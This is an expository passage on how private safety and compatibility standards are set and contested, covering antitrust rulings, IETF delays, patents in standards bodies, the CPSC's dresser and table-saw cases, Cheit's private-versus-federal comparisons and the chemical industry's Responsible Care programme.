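Seven of nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). They reasoned that a court may presume a government acts for the public, but that the NFPA's members answered to no electorate and many stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. When manufacturers, distributors and buyers agree on a product standard, they implicitly agree not to trade in whatever it excludes. Antitrust law tolerates this because standards can help buyers and competition, provided that experts judge the merits and procedures keep interested members from biasing the result. Compliance with the NFPA's rules was no defence because those rules had failed to prevent such bias.

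The Court also distinguished persuading a standards body from voting in it. Allied could argue its scientific case before the NFPA, run a publicity campaign and lobby every state legislature, but it could not fill the meeting with voters who shared its financial interest. The majority admitted that the case was close. Justice Byron White, dissenting with Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, objected that people who help write safety codes would now risk antitrust liability whenever their efforts hurt competition.

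The NFPA approved PVC conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The 1984 limit fits the concern about tall buildings, so the steel companies' argument was probably not just a pretext. But a height limit would have addressed much of that concern in 1980, and the companies organised to keep PVC out of the code altogether. The vote was not the only cause of the delay. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, Allied's lawyer quoted the jury's finding that Carlon had a full and effective appeal after the vote.

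The NFPA's one-third limit worked, since the panel approved a product that the steel companies opposed. The final vote had no such limit and was open to anyone who paid for membership, which favoured the side that spent more. This counts against proposals to reform standards bodies simply by opening up their membership.

### What antitrust law allows

American courts usually judge a safety standard that excludes a product under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Competing companies may therefore sit on the same committee, present evidence and agree on a demanding standard that some of them cannot meet. Courts are stricter when companies jointly enforce a private standard, for example by refusing to deal with firms that do not comply. The safeguards most likely to protect a standards body are expert judgement on the merits, limits on the votes of interested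 companies, and review of its decisions and interpretations by people with no stake in them.

Congress reduced the antitrust risk for careful bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its work is liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses, not three times as much, and courts must judge that work under the rule of reason. To qualify, it must meet the definition of a voluntary consensus body in the White House's Circular A-119. The Act covers interpreting a standard as well as writing it, so a body in ASME's position today could get some relief. But it does not protect the companies taking part. If the NFPA dispute happened now, Allied could still owe the full $11.4 million. The Act addresses part of Powell's complaint, that a non-profit could pay far more than the company that used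 it.

Antitrust law does not always protect excluded competitors. In *Sessions Tank Liners v. Joor* (1994), a model fire code had excluded a company's method of repairing fuel tanks, and the trial court found that a competitor had misled the code's drafters. The federal appeals court for the western states still denied the company damages, because its losses came from local governments enforcing the code and the *Noerr* doctrine barred antitrust liability for such losses. A company may therefore have a weaker antitrust claim when governments adopt a biased standard, even though the standard then does more damage.

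Antitrust law is also better suited to stopping standards that exclude competitors than standards that are too weak. Hydrolevel and Carlon knew which sales they had lost and had a strong reason to sue. If all the manufacturers on a committee agree on a lax test, as with the ISO cigarette test, there may be no injured competitor, and the people who are hurt may not find out for years. Agreements to delay safer technology can still be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The inventor of a safer table saw later brought a similar complaint against other saw makers. AI companies face related questions about how far they may agree on safety measures.

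### Delay in internet standards

Two lawsuits are too few to show how often commercial interests distort committee work. Better data exist for compatibility standards, which let products from different makers work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules computers use to exchange information, and it keeps public archives of its drafts and emails. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which means the chair must judge that there is broad agreement, well above a bare majority.

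Standards first submitted to the IETF in 1993 took an average of 490 days to finish, and those submitted in 2001 took 1,002. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial. People from private companies made up about half of the participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. But the technology might also have become more complicated over those years, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that commercial conflicts caused the slowdown.

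Simcoe (2010), the manuscript of the same article, explains how he separated commercial conflict from other causes of delay. The IETF also publishes documents that it does not endorse as standards, such as experimental ideas and advice on using a protocol. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but no company has to change its products to match them. Complexity or a slow chairman should therefore delay both kinds of document, while fights between companies over whose technology will win should mainly delay the standards.

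Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of organisations on each group's mailing list that had .com or .net addresses, and nicknamed it the "suit-to-beard ratio". He compared 773 standards with 393 unendorsed documents and found that each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly 234 extra days.

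The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 with a method that allowed for authors moving contentious proposals into the unendorsed category. The delays were concentrated in areas such as applications, where companies had new products at stake, and there was little sign of them in some older parts of the network. This pattern supports his explanation, because a general slowdown in the IETF's bureaucracy should have affected all areas.

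This extra delay was about five months longer for proposals with academic or non-profit authors than for purely commercial ones. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to offer in a compromise. A large company can win support for its proposal by accepting a competitor's design in another committee or by licensing its patents. A university researcher usually works on only one or two standards. The right to participate does not remove this disadvantage, and consumer or safety groups may well face it too.

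Longer negotiations can also produce better standards, and Simcoe did not measure how much the delay harmed users. He thought the IETF had arguably managed a very difficult transition well, given the internet's rapid growth. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a theoretical paper by Farrell and Simcoe, treats such negotiations as a war of attrition in which each side holds out for its own proposal. Delay can help identify the better proposal, because a company with a good one has more reason to wait. But letting a neutral person break deadlocks may work better than waiting, even if that person doesn't know which proposal is better.

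### Patents and meetings

Companies hold out partly because a patent becomes more valuable if a standard requires other companies to use it. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Rambus, a memory chip designer, of concealing relevant patents while it sat on a standards committee. Rambus replied that its technology was better and that the committee would have chosen it anyway. An appeals court overturned the Commission's decision in 2008. Settling such a dispute would require knowing whether standards make technologies important or mostly pick those that already are.

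Rysman and Simcoe (2008), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 724 US patents that companies had disclosed to ANSI, the IETF and two other bodies, one of which writes the Wi-Fi standards. They counted how often later patents cited each one, a common though rough measure of importance. Even before disclosure, these patents received about twice as many citations as average patents of the same age and field, so the bodies had apparently attracted or selected technology that was already important.

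Rysman and Simcoe then compared each patent's citations before and after its disclosure, making use of the different ages at which companies disclosed patents. Citations rose by 19% in their main estimate, and by 47% when they left out the two years before disclosure. In a separate comparison with ordinary patents, they attributed about 80% of the difference to selection and 20% to disclosure, which gives some support to both Rambus's argument and the Commission's. The 20% is uncertain because citations began rising about two years before disclosure. It may be too low if committees discussed the technology before the formal notice, or too high if companies disclosed patents just as these were becoming important for other reasons. The data also do not show which patents ended up in a finished standard.

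Disclosure is often vague. At the four bodies, only 22% to 33% of the notices listed a US patent. In others, companies promised to license any relevant patents they might own, or referred to unpublished applications. *Patent Disclosures and Standard-Setting* (Lerner, Tabakovic and Tirole, 2016) reports that companies with lower-quality patents are more likely to make such general statements. A committee may then adopt a design without knowing exactly which patents cover it or how good they are.

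Some companies seem to time their patent filings to standards meetings. In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2015) studied how companies obtain essential patents, those a standard cannot do without. *Just in time inventions and the development of standards*, an earlier version, covers the first 77 meetings on two mobile-phone standards, W-CDMA for third-generation networks and LTE for the fourth generation. It includes 939 participants over more than 12 years and more than 14,000 patents, counting those filed by companies that did not attend. Companies filed far more of the patents they later declared essential during or just before meetings than at other times, and the patents filed then had considerably lower technical merit.

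The timing alone could be innocent, because engineers work towards meetings as they do any deadline, and a company that presents an idea before filing may lose the right to patent it. The lower technical merit is harder to explain this way. It suggests that some companies were adding patentable details to the standard to collect royalties or trade licences. Everyone who makes a compatible phone may then have to pay for those details.

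### What users gain from compatibility

Mobile phone standards also brought large benefits. In the 1980s several European countries had incompatible mobile networks, and a phone bought in Britain did not work in Germany. GSM, the digital standard that replaced them in the 1990s, let people use the same phone across borders and let network operators buy equipment from competing suppliers. It had about two billion subscriptions worldwide by 2006. W-CDMA and LTE continued this compatibility, even though companies filed many patents around the time of the meetings that set those standards.

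Compatibility can bring large gains. Microsoft and AOL, for example, brought competing proposals for instant messaging to an IETF committee. If two incompatible services with 50 million users each are connected, every user can reach 100 million people instead of 50 million. Such a gain can easily outweigh the harm from an inferior design or some unnecessary royalties. The patents may still have done harm, because users might have had the same compatibility more cheaply. Rysman and Simcoe, like Simcoe in his work on the IETF, draw no firm conclusion about whether the public gained or lost overall.

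### Why safety standards are different

Users can see whether a compatibility standard works. Customers return a phone that cannot connect within days, and its maker loses the sale. Once most other products follow a standard, a company hurts itself by departing from it, so nobody needs to inspect products or punish violations. Economists call such standards self-enforcing. Companies may disagree bitterly about whose technology to adopt, but most of them need some standard before they can sell much.

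Safety failures are much harder to see. Suppose a fuel cutoff fails dangerously once in 100,000 years of use. An installer who fits 500 of them, each lasting 20 years, accounts for 10,000 years of use, so he has about a one in ten chance of ever hearing of an accident. He has almost no chance of noticing from experience that another design is twice as dangerous. He therefore relies on the code, which is why one letter on ASME stationery could seriously damage Hydrolevel. Similarly, buyers of plastic conduit could see that it bent easily and cost less to install, but not how its fumes would affect people in a burning tower.

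Delay also harms different people depending on the type of standard. Manufacturers lose sales when a phone standard is late, so even a company holding out for its own patent has some reason to settle. But manufacturers can often go on selling an existing product while a safety standard is delayed, leaving its users to bear the risk. Companies that gain from delay may have no reason to compromise, and the people at risk may not know that a committee is meeting.

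The distinction is not absolute, because a compatibility standard can also have hidden safety properties. The original Wi-Fi standard included an encryption method called WEP, and in 2001 researchers published a serious flaw in it. Laptops and routers from different makers still connected to each other, and most of their owners had no way of noticing that a stranger nearby could read what they sent.

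## Household products in the United States: private standards compared with government rules

Shoppers cannot tell whether a dresser will tip over when a small child climbs it. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to write binding standards for such products, as an alternative to letting industry regulate itself. In 1981, Congress told the agency to rely on private standards whenever they were good enough, according to the CPSC regulations reproduced by Chan Robles.

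### The duty to defer

The statute bars the CPSC from writing its own standard if compliance with a voluntary standard would eliminate or "adequately reduce" the risk of injury and firms are likely to comply substantially (govinfo). Under a companion section, the CPSC must abandon a rule it has begun if somebody submits an existing standard that meets both conditions (govinfo).

The law sets no numerical threshold for "adequately" or "substantial", and it does not base the decision on which standard would prevent more injuries. Suppose a product injures 10,000 people a year, and a voluntary standard would prevent 60% of the injuries if every firm followed it. If firms making 90% of the products comply, it prevents 5,400. Even if a government rule would prevent 9,000, the CPSC cannot issue it to prevent the other 3,600 if it accepts 60% as adequate.

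The duty also gives an industry committee some control over the timetable. When the CPSC starts work on a rule, the committee can propose a revision to its standard. Agency staff must then comment on the draft, test products against it and judge whether it would be adequate, and each further revision requires another assessment. Modest improvements hold off regulation better than refusing to act, which would leave the CPSC free to make its own rule.

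GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a 2012 report from Congress's audit office, identified a weakness in the second condition. Nobody routinely tracked compliance with voluntary standards, although people in the industry generally believed it was high. The GAO recommended that the CPSC consider taking a more active role in writing the standards it would have to rely on. The CPSC agreed, and since 2016 it has let staff who get permission vote on private standards committees.

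There is still a good argument for deferring to private standards. If an agency as small as the CPSC can rely on private committees for most products, it can spend its time on the few where they have failed. In *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), the political scientist Ross Cheit counted 21 active CPSC standards in 1984, some inherited from older laws, while UL alone had more than 500.

### Furniture that tips onto children

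A dresser tips over when the weight in front of its feet outweighs the weight behind them. ASTM's standard for dressers, F2057, dates from 2000, and for about two decades it relied on two simple tests of an empty dresser on a hard, level floor. In the first, a tester opened every drawer to see whether the dresser stayed upright. In the second, the tester opened only one drawer and put 50 pounds, roughly the weight of a five-year-old, on its front edge.

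Dressers are more likely to tip in a real bedroom, where several drawers may be open at once with clothes in them, the floor may be carpeted, and a climbing child pulls outwards as well as down. For example, an empty 100-pound dresser with its centre of gravity nine inches behind the front feet resists tipping with a moment of 900 inch-pounds. A 50-pound weight on a drawer 14 inches in front of the feet exerts 700 inch-pounds, so the dresser passes. If a 60-pound child climbs that drawer while three others are open, each with ten pounds of clothes centred six inches in front of the feet, the child exerts 840 inch-pounds and the clothes 180. The total is 1,020, so the dresser falls. The weight of the open drawers and the pull of the child's arms would add to that total.

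The CPSC counted about 200 children killed by falling dressers and similar units between 2000 and early 2022. Hospital emergency departments treated nearly 4,000 children a year for tip-over injuries. Not all of these dressers met the ASTM standard, which was voluntary. In 2016, after several deaths, IKEA recalled 29 million chests and dressers in the United States, many of which did not meet the standard. IKEA had told customers to anchor them to the wall. The standard also required makers to supply a restraint, but parents had to install it, and many did not know about the danger or rented homes where they were not allowed to drill into the walls.

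In 2018, some parents whose children had died formed Parents Against Tip-Overs. Its members joined the ASTM subcommittee and lobbied Congress for a mandatory standard. According to the GAO, the CPSC had begun a rulemaking in 2017, and it published its own rule in November 2022, due to take effect the following May. The rule called for testing a dresser with its drawers open and loaded while it was tilted forward, as if on carpet, and subjected to the forces of a climbing child.

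A month later Congress passed the STURDY Act (Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth), which gave industry another chance to set the standard, on stricter terms. A private standard could become law if it was published within 60 days of the Act and protected children up to 72 months old, according to *Implementation of the STURDY Act* (2023), a summary by the testing company Bureau Veritas. It also had to account for carpets, full drawers, several open drawers, the force of a moving child and a child's weight of up to 60 pounds. ASTM approved a revised F2057 on 1 February 2023, about five weeks after the president signed the Act. Work on the text had begun earlier, and CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) describes how agency staff had by then worked with manufacturers, retailers and consumer groups for more than five years.

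In April the CPSC voted 3–1 to make the ASTM version mandatory from 1 September (CPSC 2023). The agency also withdrew its own rule, which had never taken effect, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Direct Final Rule to Adopt Voluntary Standard* (2023). Commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. proposed eleven changes, all of which failed, and cast the only vote against, according to Woodworking Network. The ASTM version was weaker in one respect, because it tested the hazards separately, while the CPSC's rule had tested them in combination, as children encounter them.

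The parents' group nevertheless supported the ASTM version because the furniture industry accepted it, having challenged the CPSC's rule in court, and because it covered most of what the old test had left out. Parents on the subcommittee had also helped to improve it. But the committee adopted the strict standard only when it faced both a finished government rule and a deadline from Congress. Over the previous two decades, when the main pressure came from injury reports, it had made much smaller revisions.

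Injury totals will be slow to show whether the new standard works, because it covers only units made since September 2023 and families keep dressers for decades or pass them on. Tip-over injuries to children were also falling before then, partly because people were replacing heavy cathode-ray televisions, which often stood on dressers, with flat screens. A further decline over the next few years would therefore not by itself show that the standard was responsible. Comparing injury rates for dressers made before and after September 2023 would be more convincing, but hospital records seldom give the age of the furniture.

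### The saw that stops for a finger

Stephen Gass, a physicist, patent lawyer and amateur woodworker, invented a brake for table saws in 1999. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. Wood conducts poorly and barely changes the signal, but a person's body absorbs part of it. When the electronics detect the drop, they release a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second and drops below the table. The user typically gets a small cut and has to buy a new brake cartridge, and usually a new blade.

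The CPSC eventually proposed a test for such devices (Federal Register, 2025). A probe that stands in for a finger moves towards the spinning blade at one metre a second, and the saw may cut it no deeper than 3.5 mm. The saw therefore has about 3.5 milliseconds after contact to stop cutting. In that time, a 40-tooth blade at 4,000 revolutions a minute makes less than a quarter of a turn, and about nine teeth reach the finger. On an ordinary saw, more than 2,600 teeth pass each second until the person pulls away.

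In the mid-2010s, American emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 people a year for contact with table-saw blades, and more than 4,000 of them had lost fingers or other parts of a hand. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed requiring technology that limits these injuries. It estimated a net benefit of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year, even though it expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price. The estimate depends heavily on the value placed on a lost finger and on how many people would keep an old saw instead of buying a new one, but it would have to be much too high for the rule to cost more than it saved.

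Gass offered to license the brake to the big saw makers, reportedly for about 8% of the price of each saw. When talks failed, he founded SawStop to make the saws himself. In 2003 he and his partners petitioned the CPSC to require the technology on all table saws.

He also proposed it to the UL panel that maintained the private standard for these saws. The panel instead adopted a riving knife and an improved guard that the manufacturers had designed together. A riving knife is a plate behind the blade that stops the wood from pinching the blade and flying back at the user. Both additions were sensible, but many woodworkers take guards off because they get in the way. The CPSC later found no discernible change in injuries after the new guards arrived in about 2010. In the mid-2010s the UL panel considered requiring flesh detection but failed to reach consensus.

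The manufacturers' best objection was about patents. SawStop held dozens of them, and its owners were asking the government to force every competitor to buy a licence or invent a way around them. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Salop and Scheffman, describes a similar strategy. The worry was realistic, because when Bosch brought out its own flesh-detecting saw, SawStop persuaded the US International Trade Commission in 2017 to block imports of it for patent infringement. In 2024, more than twenty years after the petition, SawStop promised to open one of its most important remaining patents to the public if the CPSC's rule took effect. By then the earliest patents had expired and the objection was weakening.

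Product liability also gave the manufacturers a reason to resist the brake. If one big company had fitted it, people injured on other saws could have argued in court that a safer design was practical. A suit of this kind succeeded in 2010, when a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a man hurt on a Ryobi saw that had no such device. SD3, which held SawStop's patents, alleged that manufacturers had foreseen this legal risk at a trade meeting in 2001 and agreed not to adopt the technology.

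That allegation led to *SD3 v. Black & Decker*, filed in 2014, in which SD3 complained of a boycott and of bloc voting on the UL panel. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the boycott claim proceed against some of the companies but dismissed the claim about standards. Hydrolevel and Carlon had lost customers because a code appeared to exclude their products, whereas UL had merely declined to require other manufacturers to build saws like SawStop's, which remained on sale. The boycott claim later failed because SD3 had sued too late, so the courts never decided whether the manufacturers had conspired.

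The CPSC also moved slowly, taking preliminary steps in 2011, proposing a rule in 2017 and issuing a revised proposal in November 2023. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy objected that the agency had still not properly estimated the cost to small firms (*Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws*, 2024). In August 2025, after the president had removed three of its commissioners, the agency announced that it was dropping the rule (Woodworking Network, *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*). Acting Chairman Peter Feldman said that rules which impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition were no longer priorities (Morrison Foerster, *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*). Safety advocates predicted more amputations (ConsumerAffairs, *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*). The CPSC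 formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, so it would have to start again with a new one if it returned to the subject.

The duty to defer explains only part of this history. It encouraged the CPSC to wait while the UL panel tried guards and then considered flesh detection. But by 2017 the agency had concluded that the private standard was inadequate, which legally freed it to act, yet it still had no rule eight years later. Opponents of a rule can fairly say that anyone who wants a SawStop has been able to buy one since 2004, and that an adult woodworker, unlike a toddler, chooses the risk. This argument is weaker for employees and students, who use whatever saw is in the workshop.

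### Ross Cheit's four comparisons

The dresser and table saw cases became well known because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how private committees usually compare with regulators. For a more systematic comparison, Cheit looked for hazards on which a private body and a federal agency had each written a standard. He found four usable pairs and conducted 72 interviews in 1984 and 1985 with the people involved. He also watched one private committee revise its text.

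**Grain elevators.** Grain dust can explode when it hangs in the air, and a small first blast shakes loose the dust on floors and beams, which fuels a much larger one. Explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people from 1976 to 1987. The NFPA, which also produced the electrical code in the conduit dispute, wrote the private standard. Its only requirement for sweeping up dust was that operators remove it "concurrently with operations". Committee members laughed when Cheit asked what that phrase meant. Most of the standard's provisions applied only to new buildings.

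Grain dust explosions in a single week of December 1977 killed 59 people, and the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began work on a rule that took ten years to complete. The final version required operators to deal with dust in the most dangerous areas once it was an eighth of an inch deep. The industry said no such number could be scientific. Yet Continental Grain, whose representative chaired the NFPA committee, already used an eighth of an inch in its own facilities. Cheit's explanation was that explosions usually led to lawsuits, in which the injured side could have quoted a precise private standard.

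Cheit thought OSHA's rule worthwhile and clearly better than the private standard on the main hazard. He put its benefits at $143 million to $286 million a year and its costs between OSHA's estimate of $113 million and the industry's of $240 million. An appeals court upheld most of the rule but told OSHA to reconsider whether the dust limit was affordable. Cheit's casualty figures also show how hard it is to credit any rule with a fall in deaths. Explosions killed 120 people in the first six years of the period he studied and 26 in the last six, but OSHA didn't publish its rule until the period's final day. Lower grain sales explain part of the decline, and fear of more explosions like those of 1977 may explain some of the rest.

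**Aircraft cabin fires.** The private standard was stricter than the government rule on the equipment that both covered. After a fire on an Air Canada flight killed 23 people in June 1983, Congress put pressure on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which completed a rule within ten months of proposing it. The rule required smoke detectors in lavatories, automatic extinguishers in their waste bins and more hand-held extinguishers in the cabin. The official drafting it learned that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) had a standard for aircraft extinguishers only when the NFPA wrote in to suggest it. The NFPA standard called for more extinguishers than the FAA rule and banned a carbon dioxide type that the FAA still allowed.

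Cheit doubted that either standard was worth its cost. The FAA had calculated that benefits would be three times the costs, but only by assuming two catastrophic cabin fires every ten years, when the Air Canada fire was the first fatal one in the United States. The agency also accepted household smoke detectors that the people who tested them thought unsuitable for aircraft. Neither the NFPA nor the FAA required a flexible hose on extinguishers, a cheap improvement that an airline's tests suggested could make them up to ten times as effective. The strictness of the NFPA standard may have mattered little anyway, since Cheit found no evidence that airlines or aircraft makers used it.

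UL had tested wood stoves for more than 25 years when Adam Paul Banner, a retired chemist who sold them, petitioned the CPSC in 1977 about their poor labels. The CPSC took two years to grant his petition and then wrote a rule that covered only labels. In the meantime, the share of new stoves certified to UL's standard rose from about 10% to about 80%, and UL improved its own labels to match most of what the CPSC wanted. The agency went ahead because some new stoves were still uncertified. Compliance with its rule was about 70% at best, and possibly less than half. Building inspectors and insurers were already asking for UL's mark, while the CPSC had trouble finding some of the small workshops that made stoves.

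Cheit judged that the government rule cost more than it was worth, apart from the pressure it put on UL. But UL's standard had a serious gap. It did not measure how much creosote a stove produced, although this tar builds up in chimneys and caused about 60% of stove fires. UL told critics that it was waiting for more research. One of its engineers told Cheit that UL would add a test if the industry asked for one and paid for it. The CPSC could have filled the gap but chose the easier subject of labels.

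Gas heaters without a flue release their exhaust into the room and can poison people with carbon monoxide as they sleep. The American Gas Association's laboratory certified these heaters to a private standard that was demanding in most respects and had become stricter over time. But a sensor that shuts the heater off when oxygen runs low was optional under the standard, even though it had been on sale in Europe since 1961. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received a petition in 1974 to ban space heaters, but did not seriously consider the sensor until a French manufacturer promoted it at a hearing in 1978. The CPSC then made the sensor compulsory and set a firm date for the requirement.

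The sensor rule was the government's clearest success. Every maker adopted the sensor, the predicted nuisance shutdowns did not become a significant problem, and the private standard made the sensor mandatory too. The CPSC then repealed its own rule, largely because it overrode bans on these heaters in many cities and states, which were petitioning to restore them. Cheit could not tell how many lives the sensor saved. He could not find the source of the CPSC's figure of 70 deaths a year, which had circulated for a decade.

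He again suspected that liability had held the private committee back. A manufacturer could blame the customer for a poisoning in an unventilated room, but it might have to pay if a safety device failed. Private engineers also tended to regard such deaths as a "consumer problem", because nobody had died while using a heater correctly. The furniture industry's reliance on wall anchors and the saw makers' reliance on guards reflect the same attitude. It partly explains which hazards these committees leave out, without assuming that anyone acted in bad faith.

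### Would a government rule have been stricter or sooner?

In all four of Cheit's pairs, the private standard came before the public one, by more than fifty years for grain elevators and by decades for wood stoves and gas heaters. Critics of private standards often assume that a public rule would have come sooner, but these cases give that little support. The FAA acted quickly once it faced a disaster and an angry Congress, but OSHA took ten years to issue its rule, and the CPSC took about six to require a sensor that was already on the market. Private bodies also revised their standards repeatedly, while agencies tended to write a rule once, after an accident, and leave it unchanged.

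The claim that government rules are stricter has better support, though mainly on particular hazards. OSHA went further than its private counterpart on dust, and the CPSC did on carbon monoxide, the most important hazards in their respective comparisons. But the NFPA went further on extinguishers, and UL's tests of how hot a stove makes the surrounding walls had no federal equivalent. Engineers dominated the private committees, and Cheit found that they could be zealous about technical safety, sometimes beyond what the benefits justified. They were much less willing to regulate housekeeping, training or how customers used a product. *Setting Safety Standards*, Brown University's summary of the book, says government is better placed to survey real-world experience and sponsor research.

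Four pairs are too few to show how often either side does better, and Cheit's way of choosing them probably made the private side look better. He wanted to know how good private standards could be, so he picked bodies with strong reputations and left out trade associations, which he considered the most suspect. Because each pair needed a government standard as well as a private one, he also had to leave out every hazard on which the government had never finished a rule. That excluded cases like the table saw, where the private standard fell short and the government never issued one, as well as the thousands of private standards that nobody in government had felt any need to duplicate.

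The two sides were not independent either. UL changed its labels because the CPSC was watching, and the gas heater committee made its sensor mandatory because a federal rule was coming. A private standard written under threat of regulation doesn't reliably show what the industry would do if left alone. Cheit mostly judged the rules by their contents and by estimates of costs and benefits, because injury records were too poor to do more. Fire reports, for instance, did not distinguish certified stoves from uncertified ones. His evidence is therefore much more useful for explaining why each side wrote the rule it did than for estimating how many people either rule saved.

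Cheit suggested that agencies should find and fill gaps in private standards and leave the rest alone. The gas heater rule did this by requiring a single device. The proposed table-saw rule would similarly have added one performance test to a UL standard that already covered wiring, guards and kickback.

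## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have much better data on the chemical industry than Cheit had on his four pairs of standards. Since 1987, all but the smallest American chemical plants have had to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on their releases of toxic chemicals. Some of those plants belong to companies that follow Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, and many do not, so economists have been able to compare the two groups.

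### Bhopal and the industry's reputation

Responsible Care began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada asked people at various distances from its plants what they thought of the company. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole. Dow could not repair its image alone, however well it ran its plants, which is the situation club theory describes. The Canadian trade association had written a one-page statement of principles in 1979, but several members resisted signing it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat it as the standard of care after an accident. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association made the statement a condition of membership that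 year and later added detailed codes. It hoped to prevent both stricter regulation and another disaster.

The American industry followed in 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt the programme. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association's members, about 180 by the late 1990s, made most of the industry's output, but more than a thousand mostly smaller firms did not belong and did not have to adopt the programme.

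Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport and customers' handling of products. The codes listed more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste and releases without specifying an amount. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

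Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it never expelled anyone. King and Lenox partly attribute this to antitrust law, since competitors who jointly punish another firm risk a lawsuit. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), adds that a trade association depends on its members' dues, and that a firm that resigns still benefits from much of the association's lobbying. The Canadian association, however, twice obtained a favourable opinion from the competition authority, introduced outside verification in 1994 and asked one member to leave.

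The American association tightened its approach slowly. At first it set no deadline, and only a consultant knew how each member was doing. From 1994 members could volunteer for an outside review, but the reviewers checked only that a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan worked. In 1996 the association told members to finish adopting the codes by the end of 1999 and began giving the names of laggards to a committee of its board, which urged those firms to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the public did not learn who they were.

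### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members made up less than a tenth of the firms but owned about a third of the plants. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to chemicals that require an emergency report after a smaller spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction.

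In 1990 members were dirtier than other firms of their size and branch, and they also tended to operate in dirtier branches. Over the next six years their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main comparison, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past. That test had little usable data, because only firms that joined or left during those years could reveal an effect. The evidence that members failed to improve faster than non-members is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly.

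The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after 1990. But almost all the acceleration came from non-members. Their average annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. It is at least as likely that non-members were responding to the EPA, which had just begun to publish each plant's releases. Many non-members were small firms that had probably faced less scrutiny before.

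### Why a dirty company might want to belong

King and Lenox call the programme a possible "smoke screen". If companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, regulators and campaigners can learn something from the differences. Once they all belong to the same programme, the careless ones are harder to identify. Membership can also help protect a company after an accident, because it can argue that it followed accepted practice. Companies with something to hide benefit most from both effects, and without outside checks they can get these benefits by doing little more than paying their dues.

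The history only partly supports the explanation that dirty firms joined to hide behind the programme. Most members had belonged to the association before the American programme existed, so they cannot have joined for that reason, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms to join afterwards. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. It is more plausible that companies already in the association relaxed their efforts once the programme had eased some of the pressure on them. The industry did get some of the protection it wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the programme began.

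### How an instrumental variable works

If members cut pollution slowly, the programme may have made them complacent, or it may contain companies that find pollution hard to cut. The second explanation is a selection effect. Selection could also make the programme look more effective than it is, if companies that already planned to clean up were the most eager to join. Researchers can adjust for company size and branch of the industry, but not for differences they cannot measure.

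One way round this is to use an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other connection with the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* illustrates the idea with Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less, because it has to do part of the work anyway. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana, where the pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect pollution. If plants whose owners face such pressure elsewhere pollute more than similar plants whose owners do not, the likely reason is that more of them are in the programme.

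Suppose that 60% of the plants whose owners are under pressure elsewhere are in the programme, compared with 40% of the other plants, and that the first group pollutes 2% more on average. The difference in membership is 20 percentage points, so membership raises a plant's pollution by about 2% ÷ 0.2, or 10%. This calculation uses only the differences in membership caused by outside pressure, and leaves out companies' private reasons for joining.

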